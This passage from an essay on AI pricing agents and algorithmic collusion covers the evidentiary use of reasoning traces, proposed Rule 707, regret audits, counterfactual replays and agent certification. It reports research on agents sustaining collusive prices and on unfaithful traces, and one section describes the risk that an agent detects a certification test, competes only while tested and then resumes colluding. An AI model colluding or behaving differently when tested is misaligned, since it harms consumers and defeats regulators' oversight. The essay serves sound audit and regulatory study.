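A firm might also allege that someone fabricated the trace. Text is easy to fake, but courts have seen little of this so far. Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026) notes that only 15 of 931 judges surveyed had faced a deepfake challenge. Furman's *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (2026) sets out a draft rule that the committee, which advises the federal judiciary, is keeping in reserve. A party alleging AI fabrication would first have to offer evidence of it, and the other side would then have to show that the item was more likely than not authentic.

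The next objection is that the traces are hearsay, meaning out-of-court statements offered to prove what they assert. The federal rules define a statement as a person's assertion, so machine text is not hearsay. Furman adds a practical reason, that the remedy for hearsay is cross-examination and nobody can cross-examine an AI process. Oddly, this means a manager's memo about why the price stayed high has to satisfy the hearsay rules, while an agent's note on the same subject does not.

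In the abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026), law professor Jeffrey Bellin proposes closing that gap by extending the definition of hearsay to AI statements. He points out that no rule squarely stops an ordinary witness from testifying that ChatGPT identified the culprit. Under his proposal, courts could use the existing hearsay exceptions to decide which AI statements to admit.

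Even under Bellin's proposal, whether the text is hearsay would depend on why a party offers it. A plaintiff might use a plans file to show what the agent read before setting its next price, a trace to show what a manager knew after reading it, or a message to show that one agent offered to fix prices with another. None of these uses requires the text to be true, so none would be hearsay. A plaintiff who offers the trace to prove why the agent held its price does need it to be true, and the evidence on faithfulness is weakest for this use.

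If AI statements did become hearsay, plaintiffs would argue that a trace is the firm's own statement, which they may use against it. The rules treat a statement by a party's agent or employee as the party's own if it concerns a matter within that person's job. However, the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of American law, treats computer programs as instruments of their users, not as legal agents. Relying on a manager's reaction would be simpler. If the manager forwards the trace with the comment "exactly right, keep doing this", the firm has adopted the statement, though it can still argue that the statement was wrong.

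### Expert testimony and proposed Rule 707

Most juries would need an expert to explain what a trace is and whether it affected the price. Rule 702 requires expert testimony to be helpful, based on sufficient facts, and the product of reliable methods reliably applied. Testimony from an expert who only read the traces and concluded that the agent had colluded would probably not meet that standard, because jurors could read the traces themselves.

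Rule 702 does not clearly apply when a party offers AI output without an expert. Proposed Rule 707 would apply Rule 702's standards to AI output that would count as expert testimony if a person gave it. Furman's redraft would ordinarily require an expert to explain how the system produced the output, but in exceptional cases a court could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests.

The rule may well not cover an agent's own trace, because a statement like "I kept the price at 1.90 because Firm B would match a cut" resembles a witness's account of his own reasons more than an expert opinion. The rule would much more clearly cover a monitor's verdict on the trace. The draft note raises the questions of whether anyone has validated the system in similar circumstances, what records it keeps and deletes, and whether anyone can reproduce its output. A monitor like Llama-3.3-70B, which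 gave Riemer and colleagues' competitive agents higher collusion scores than their collusive ones, should fail the validation test.

The proposal may never take effect. It was published in August 2025, and in June 2026 the committee that oversees the federal rules sent it back for further study, according to Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. In May, Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) put the earliest possible date more than three years away. Experts consulted by the advisory committee on 15 October struggled to distinguish AI-generated conclusions from ordinary software, according to Baker Botts. Overley's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* (2026) reported that by November officials were "inching toward mothballing" the project. So for some years judges will have to use Rule 702 for experts and their general power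 to exclude evidence that would mislead a jury.

### The European approach

EU competition cases have no jury and few rules of admissibility. The Commission may rely on almost any evidence it has obtained lawfully, and the EU courts ask how reliable it is. In *Goldfish* (2016), the General Court let the Commission use phone calls that one participant in a shrimp cartel had secretly recorded. In the *Cement* cases (2000), the same court listed what affects a document's credibility: who wrote it, in what circumstances, for whom, and whether it seems sound on its face.

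Traces satisfy some of the factors on that list better than others. An agent writes its trace at the time of the decision and usually not for investigators, and both facts would count in favour of an executive's note. But a court can assume that an executive knew his own reasons, while it is disputed whether a model's trace gives the actual reasons for its decision. The freer approach lets a European authority put a trace in its file without arguing about hearsay, and the court then considers the trace's faithfulness when deciding how much weight to give it.

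### Traces compared with executives' emails

Antitrust lawyers have argued for decades about how much incriminating business documents prove. In a 1989 case about egg prices, Judge Frank Easterbrook warned that evidence of intent does little to distinguish hard competition from unlawful conduct, since every vigorous competitor wants to beat its rivals. But executives sometimes write down what they would never admit in court. Posner's corn syrup opinion sent the case to trial partly because of internal remarks, including one that competitors are friends and customers are the enemy.

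In the text-message case, however, Posner gave little weight to an email in which a T-Mobile executive called his company's price increase collusive, even though the executive then wanted the exchange deleted. Posner discounted it because the executive had played no part in the pricing decision and could have meant tacit collusion, which is lawful. Both points apply to AI pricing agents. A summary of a reasoning trace also comes from a source that did not set the price, and a model can use "collusion" as loosely as an executive does.

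Lawyers can question an executive under oath about an email, but they can't rerun the decision that led him to write it. With a trace, an expert who can still run the same model can restore the agent's situation and generate 200 more traces. Because the model samples its text, the same prompt and price history can produce a different explanation each time. If the agent charges about 1.90 in 180 of the new traces and mentions retaliation in only 6, the sentence about retaliation in the original log was probably incidental. This test requires the prompt, the price history and the exact version of the model, which the developer may have withdrawn by the time of the trial.

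Volume also changes what a single sentence is worth. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a competitive agent refers to an "understanding" with its rival in 1 of every 1,000 traces and a colluding agent in 10. An agent that reprices every hour writes 8,760 traces a year. If the traces are independent, the chance that the competitive agent writes the phrase at least once is

1 − 0.999⁸⁷⁶⁰ ≈ 0.9998

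The plaintiff's lawyers will almost certainly find a sentence that suggests collusion whether or not the agent colluded, so finding one proves almost nothing. The number of such sentences would be informative, since the competitive agent's log would contain about 9 and the colluding agent's about 88. A judge should therefore be wary of a few quoted lines and ask how often such lines appear in the whole log. No one can answer that if the firm kept only part of the log.

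### Incentives to keep or delete logs

A firm that considers only its legal risk has reasons not to log reasoning traces, since every trace is a possible exhibit and the firm loses nothing by switching summaries off. Newer Claude models leave summaries off by default, so the firm doesn't have to decide, and a court could hardly infer guilt from a setting that most customers never changed.

Compliance guidance, by contrast, gives firms a reason to keep reasoning traces, but only a weak one. The Justice Department's 2024 guidelines cover whether a firm assesses antitrust risk when it adopts new pricing tools and whether compliance staff take part. Glad added that a firm cannot claim to have a serious compliance programme if nobody there understands how its pricing technology works. In its advice on Glad's speech, the law firm DLA Piper tells clients to list every pricing tool, document what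 data goes in and where the prices go, monitor the outputs frequently, and set clear rules for preserving messages. A firm could do all of this without saving any reasoning traces.

Logs are most useful to a firm that has had no contact with its rivals, since they can show that it reached a high price on its own. They also help a firm that discovers collusion and wants leniency, which the department reserves for the first company to report a cartel. Both benefits are uncertain when a firm decides what to log, whereas the risk of recording something embarrassing is obvious. Logging will probably remain patchy unless authorities require it, for example as a condition of a settlement.

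### A hypothetical case

In an invented case, Northline and Baywater run the only ferries on one route in the United States, and both get their pricing agent from the same vendor. In January, Northline's agent raises the fare from $74 to $95, and Baywater's follows within a week. Fuel costs have not changed. Fourteen months later, passengers sue, alleging parallel fares, emptier ferries, and a vendor that receives both companies' unsold-seat figures. The judge lets the case proceed because of the seat figures, since parallel fares alone would not have been enough.

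The developer's copies from January no longer exist. Northline's vendor account contains about 10,000 hourly plans files and the summaries of the agent's reasoning. Baywater never switched summaries on, and for three months after the complaint it forgot to suspend the automatic deletion of its plans files. The judge finds carelessness but no intent to deprive the passengers of evidence. She lets the passengers tell the jury about the missing files but refuses to order a presumption against Baywater.

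The passengers' lawyers find "price war" in 90 of Northline's files, and one line that reads, "Baywater's forecast uses our seat data, so it will not undercut us." A vendor engineer certifies the logs. Northline objects that the traces are hearsay, but the judge overrules the objection because no person wrote them. She excludes an AI monitor's collusion scores for the traces because the passengers' expert never tested the monitor on agents whose conduct was known. She allows the expert to report how often each phrase appears in the full log.

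Both companies then ask for judgment without a trial. The judge does not count the 90 price-war notes as evidence of an agreement, because a ferry company acting alone would also want to avoid a price war. The agent might have invented the line about seat data, but that line led the lawyers to the vendor's database, which shows that each company's figures were used in setting the other's fares. It also led them to emails in which both pricing managers discussed this with the vendor. The judge sends the case to trial because of the database and the emails. If the database had shown that the vendor kept the two companies' figures apart, she would have dismissed the claim despite the line in the log.

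## Testing how an agent prices instead of reading its reasoning

The judge in the ferry case sent it to trial because of a database and some emails, and nobody had to establish how Northline's agent would have responded if Baywater had cut its fare to $80. An authority that wants to know what keeps the fares high does need to establish that. It can do so without relying on a trace by using conduct tests, which assess an agent by its prices regardless of what it writes. Some of these tests use only public data, while others require a working copy of the agent.

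### Screening prices and margins

An auditor can screen market data for prices or margins that are hard to explain by competition. This doesn't require the firm's cooperation, but the auditor has to estimate costs and demand to judge a margin.

Suppose both firms in the pricing game charge 1.79 and each serves 41 per cent of the market. A firm pricing competitively with that share would have a margin of μ/(1 − s) = 0.25 / 0.59 = 0.42. The actual margin is 0.79, which looks suspicious. But if the auditor has overestimated customers' willingness to switch and μ is really 0.465, the competitive margin is also 0.79, and the price is not evidence of collusion.

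A screen based on profit can also miss high prices. In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) ran markets with four firms, where the Nash price is 1.33 and the monopoly price is 2.05. When all four firms used OpenAI's GPT-5-nano, the profit measure Δ averaged −0.15, which looks like fierce competition, but the average price was 2.62, above the monopoly price.

Comparing firms with each other also has problems. *Collusion with Competitive Marginals* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that honest bidders in one auction market moved together so closely that a screen for suspicious correlation would need a very high threshold. *LLM Collusion* (Cao and Hu, 2026) shows in a theoretical model that sellers who rely on the same language model can keep average prices high while occasional low prices give them plausible deniability. Screens are therefore more useful for choosing markets to investigate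 than for deciding cases.

### Auditing a price history

Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, propose an audit of the seller's own records. They treat a seller as non-collusive if it comes close to earning as much as it could have, given the prices its rivals actually charged. For each price the agent used, the auditor looks for a replacement that would have earned more on average in the same periods. The average gain from the best set of replacements is the agent's calibrated regret:

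regret = max over σ of (1/T) Σₜ [π(σ(pₜ)) − π(pₜ)]

Here T is the number of periods, π is the profit from a price, and σ is a fixed rule that maps each price to another price or to itself.

If both firms in the pricing game always charge 1.925, one firm could raise its profit from 33.75 to 41.17 per period by charging 1.66 instead, so its regret is 7.42 per period. At the Nash price of 1.473, neither firm could earn more by changing its price, so the regret is 0. Because the calculation holds the rival's prices fixed, a firm cannot justify a high price by saying that its rival would have retaliated against a lower one. The audit would therefore fail agents for conduct that is now lawful, and an authority would need a new legal basis to impose it, as it would for Harrington's ban on collusive pricing rules.

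The auditor looks for a separate replacement for each price because a seller could otherwise hide collusion behind useful private information. In an example by Hartline and colleagues, a seller can tell which buyers will not pay much. It charges them 0.30 and colludes with its rival to charge everyone else 0.66. No single price for all buyers would have earned the seller more, but lowering only the 0.66 price to 0.60 would have.

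The auditor needs to know what the agent would have sold at prices it did not charge, so the agent has to vary its prices at random and record the probability of each. The original version of the audit required every possible price to have some chance of being charged. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025) drops that requirement and instead uses the highest regret compatible with the data. An agent that charged 1.90 every period would probably fail this version, because its records could not rule out that a lower price would have earned far more.

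The auditor also has to accept any unit cost within a plausible range, since only the firm knows its true cost. Hartline and colleagues show that an algorithm can pass the audit by pricing as if its costs were higher. In the pricing game, a price of 1.925 would be the best response to a rival charging 1.925 if the firm's unit cost were 1.53 instead of 1. The audit catches the firm only if the auditor can rule out a cost that high. Failing the audit does not prove collusion, because an agent that prices badly without colluding also has high regret.

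This audit uses prices from the real market, so the agent has no artificial test to recognise. Hartline and colleagues prefer it to simulated testing, which can cover only a small fraction of the situations an agent may meet.

### Replaying the market after a price cut

A price history does not show how a rival would have responded to a price cut that nobody made. Fish and colleagues tried to infer this from how agents' prices followed each other, but Tran and Yu found that such evidence can mislead. In the pricing game, even a firm that cares only about current profit, and has no plan to punish anyone, adjusts to a rival's cut by lowering its own price by 29% to 44% as much.

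Tran and Yu instead test how a rival responds to a forced price cut. They make two copies of a running market, including the price history, the agents' notes and the random numbers that govern the models' sampling. In one copy, they force a firm to cut its price by 10 per cent for one period, say from 1.81 to 1.63. They leave the other copy unchanged and let both continue. If the rival next charges 1.63 in the first copy and 1.81 in the second, it has matched the cut in full, which counts as a response of 1.

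They classify an agent as punishing if its response is larger than that of a firm maximising current profit and if the price cut is unprofitable for the firm that made it. To check the second condition, they add up that firm's profits in the period of the cut and the next four to eight periods, giving later profits slightly less weight, and subtract what it earned in the unchanged copy. They also tested the method on agents they expected to punish. Q-learning algorithms lowered their prices by 1.3 times the cut, and the firm that made the cut lost money.

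The replay can distinguish agents that a screen cannot, as two kinds of small agent that Tran and Yu trained show. Pairs of either kind charged twice their cost and earned about one and a half times the Nash profit, so a screen could not have told them apart. Agents trained against a rival that copied their last price ignored a 10 per cent price cut, and the firm that made it gained 39 per cent of a period's Nash profit. Agents trained against a rival that kept undercutting them matched the cut in full, and the firm that made it lost 18 per cent by the same measure. Only the second kind had a scheme that met Harrington's definition of collusion, and only four of nine training runs produced that scheme.

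Retaliation can also occur without high profits. GPT-5.2 matched a 10 per cent price cut in full, whereas a firm maximising current profit would match 37 per cent of it. But GPT-5.2 reached cartel-like prices in only two of eight sessions, and its average profit was not significantly above the Nash level. An authority would have to consider the replay together with the price, especially since many ordinary shops promise to match their competitors' prices.

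The result depends on the size of the price cut the auditor chooses. Against the agents that matched prices, cuts of up to 5 per cent were profitable, while cuts of 20 per cent lost money. A one-period cut would also miss an agent that punishes only persistent undercutting. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, a 2026 study of learning algorithms, likewise forced one firm to cut its price and found retaliation in every run it retained. The severity of the retaliation varied between runs.

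Testing is also harder when an auditor can only reach a model through a company's service. When Tran and Yu ran the models themselves, two unchanged copies gave the same answers in 94 to 98 per cent of calls. Through OpenAI's service, they did so in only 23 to 45 per cent, so testing a commercial model takes more runs. An auditor also can't copy a real market, so the replay would need simulated customers, who might respond to prices differently from real ones.

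*Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs* (Eschenbaum and Meylahn, 2026) records what pricing algorithms would charge in every possible situation, which requires no simulated customers. It then maps each pair of prices to the pair that would follow. In its competitive example with three possible prices, every pair leads straight to the low price. In its collusive examples, almost every pair leads to a period of low prices before returning to the high one. Across 1,800 pairs of Q-learning algorithms, three measures of this pattern had correlations with Δ of between 0.57 and 0.67 in absolute value. The method misses punishment that never ends, and a language model that reads 100 periods of history has too many possible situations to map.

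### Certifying agents before firms use them

In *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements*, Riemer and colleagues argue that firms should have to get their agents certified before letting them make market decisions. Authorities would presume that a firm using a reasoning agent intends to collude unless the firm shows by testing that the agent competes. The team leaves the full design to others but sets out four principles:

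- The tests stay off the public internet and change often, so that developers cannot train models to pass them.
- Certifiers measure Δ from actual prices and profits, ignore what the agent says about its intentions, and also require sensible pricing near the Nash level.
- The agent faces varied opponents, including copies of itself and agents already known to collude or compete.
- The certificate covers one fixed prompt template, and becomes void if the firm adds instructions, fine-tunes the model or alters its internal activity.

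The sensible-pricing requirement matters because agents can have a low Δ and still charge high prices. When Riemer and colleagues told their small DeepSeek agents to avoid collusion, Δ fell from 0.442 to 0.188, but the average price rose from 1.669 to 1.900. Adding Wikipedia's definition of a cartel lowered Δ to 0.013 and raised the price to 2.068. A certifier who looked only at Δ would have approved agents that charged more than a monopolist. Similar prompts worked better with GPT-5.4.

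Fixing the prompt is probably not enough. Bichler and colleagues found that agents shown the full price history, including the rival's prices, could keep prices high even when the two firms sold identical goods. Agents that received summaries and updated their pricing only every 25 or 50 periods moved towards competitive prices. In tests that changed one feature at a time, hiding the rival's prices and summarising the history had the largest effects. A certificate would therefore also have to specify what data the agent receives and in what form.

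Riemer and colleagues worry that an agent might detect the test, price competitively until it ends and then resume colluding, much as Volkswagen's cars detected emissions tests. They do not expect the agent's trace to reveal this, because the traces in their judging experiment did not reveal changes in pricing. They suggest looking inside the model for signs that it is treating the situation as a test, and counteracting them. Only the developer could do that for most commercial models. Replaying situations from the firm's own logs might also help, because the agent would receive its usual kind of input.

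Riemer and colleagues answer several objections to certification. One is that human managers may lawfully watch their rivals and keep prices high, so the law should not hold software to a stricter standard. They reply that the law tolerates tacit collusion because people find it hard to sustain, and that this reason does not apply to agents that sustain it easily. This is an argument for new law, though certification, like Harrington's ban, would avoid Breyer's objection about remedies.

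Riemer and colleagues answer the objection that existing law is enough because courts can infer coordination from market structure and price patterns, or regulators can act on harmful effects alone. They say that the doctrine still depends on agreement or intent, and that high prices often have innocent causes. The second point is also a reason against certification by Δ, because Tran and Yu's agents that ignored price cuts would have failed such a test even though they punished nobody. To identify collusion in Harrington's sense, certifiers also need replays.

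One objection is that results from laboratory games may not hold in real markets, because the games leave out uncertain demand, differing costs and new competitors. Riemer and colleagues respond that the same could be said of any simulation, and that nobody can measure Δ in a real market because the demand function is unknown. They add that simple games, if anything, understate the risk, because real markets have predictable seasons and stable sets of competitors. This claim is doubtful, because laboratory agents usually face copies of themselves, while real competitors differ from one another.

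### Why the choice of opponents matters

In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how much such differences matter. They ran the two-firm game with DeepSeek agents ten times for each pairing. The last column below converts the average prices to Δ, assuming both firms charged the average.

| Pairing | Average price | Above Nash price | Approximate Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
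| Two patient agents | 1.80 | 22% | 0.91 |
| Patient agent and one that values only current profit | 1.62 | 10% | 0.49 |
| Agent that sees its rival's past prices and one that does not | 1.58 | 7% | 0.36 |
| Larger and smaller model, both patient | 1.78 | 21% | 0.86 |

Differences in patience and data access weakened collusion but did not end it, and a difference in model size had little effect. Keppo and colleagues also report that collusion broke down with five sellers, whose prices ended 3 per cent above the competitive level, but they used the Nash price for two firms as that level. If demand otherwise stayed the same, the Nash price for five firms would be about 1.31, and the sellers' price of 1.51 would be 15 per cent above it.

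Lee tested markets in which four firms used inexpensive versions of Gemini, Claude, GPT and DeepSeek, in 11 combinations with 20 runs each. The average Δ was 0.31 in mixed markets and 0.40 in single-model markets, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The combination of models seemed to matter more. Δ was 0.24 when all four firms used DeepSeek, 0.73 when two of them used Gemini instead, and 0.02 when each firm used a different model. Most comparisons of individual combinations were not significant after correction for multiple testing, but they suggest that a certificate based only on self-play could be badly wrong about an agent.

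In the markets that combined Gemini and DeepSeek, Gemini charged 1.85 on average and DeepSeek 1.79. The DeepSeek firms had a Δ of 0.87, compared with 0.59 for the Gemini firms. An authority that pursued the most profitable firms would have picked the ones that undercut rather than the ones that kept prices up.

This creates a problem for the certification proposal. Suppose a certifier tests an agent in the two-firm game against a rival that always charges 1.925. The most competitive response is to charge 1.66, which earns the agent 41.17 and gives it a Δ of 1.65, far above that of a perfect cartel. Even the average Δ of the two firms is 0.72, so an agent could fail the test for competing. Against a collusive opponent, the certifier should therefore compare the agent's price with the best response to that opponent.

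### Using traces to choose and interpret tests

An auditor who cannot test every situation can use a reasoning trace to choose which ones to test. Suppose an agent writes, "Ignore short promotions. If Firm B stays below 1.80 for three periods, charge 1.50 until it goes back up." A replay in which Firm B cuts its price for one period would show no retaliation. An auditor who had read the trace would hold Firm B's price at 1.70 for three periods and see whether the agent drops its own to 1.50. If it does, the authority has evidence of the policy that does not depend on the trace being faithful.

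An auditor can test a stated reason by rerunning the decision with and without the fact it cites, as Bürger and colleagues did with the patient's sex. If an agent writes that it holds its price at 1.90 because its rival matched an earlier cut, the auditor would remove that episode from both the price history and the plans file. If the agent then cuts its price no more often than before, the stated reason probably had little effect.

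One of Lee's results shows how a test can correct the impression left by an incriminating trace. In 4 of the 20 markets where every firm used Gemini, prices froze at 3.00. The agents described this as a stable cooperative equilibrium that no firm had an incentive to leave, which a monitor might well flag as collusion. But each firm earned only 0.034 per potential customer, and any one firm could have earned 0.54 by cutting its price to 1.80. Even if its rivals then charged the Nash price forever, it could have earned 0.08, more than twice what it earned at 3.00. Fear of such a price war therefore could not justify staying at 3.00, so the agents had misread their market.

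Auditors should test agents with some standard price cuts, whatever the traces contain. GPT-5-nano used words related to collusion or cooperation in less than 1 per cent of its notes, so its vocabulary would not have prompted an auditor to look at its prices.

### Agreement and knowledge

A replay can show that an agent retaliates, but a firm may lawfully decide on its own to match its rival's price cuts. If Northline's and Baywater's agents both match cuts, they may have reached the same policy separately, particularly if they run on the same model. The replay doesn't show whether the companies exchanged assurances or pooled their data. The passengers would still need the vendor's database and the managers' emails to prove an agreement.

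A test run after the passengers sued also could not show what Northline's manager knew when the agent raised the fare, but tests the company ran earlier could. If its compliance team had replayed a fare cut, seen the agent retaliate and told the manager, who left the agent running, the test report would be evidence of what the manager knew, though not of an agreement.
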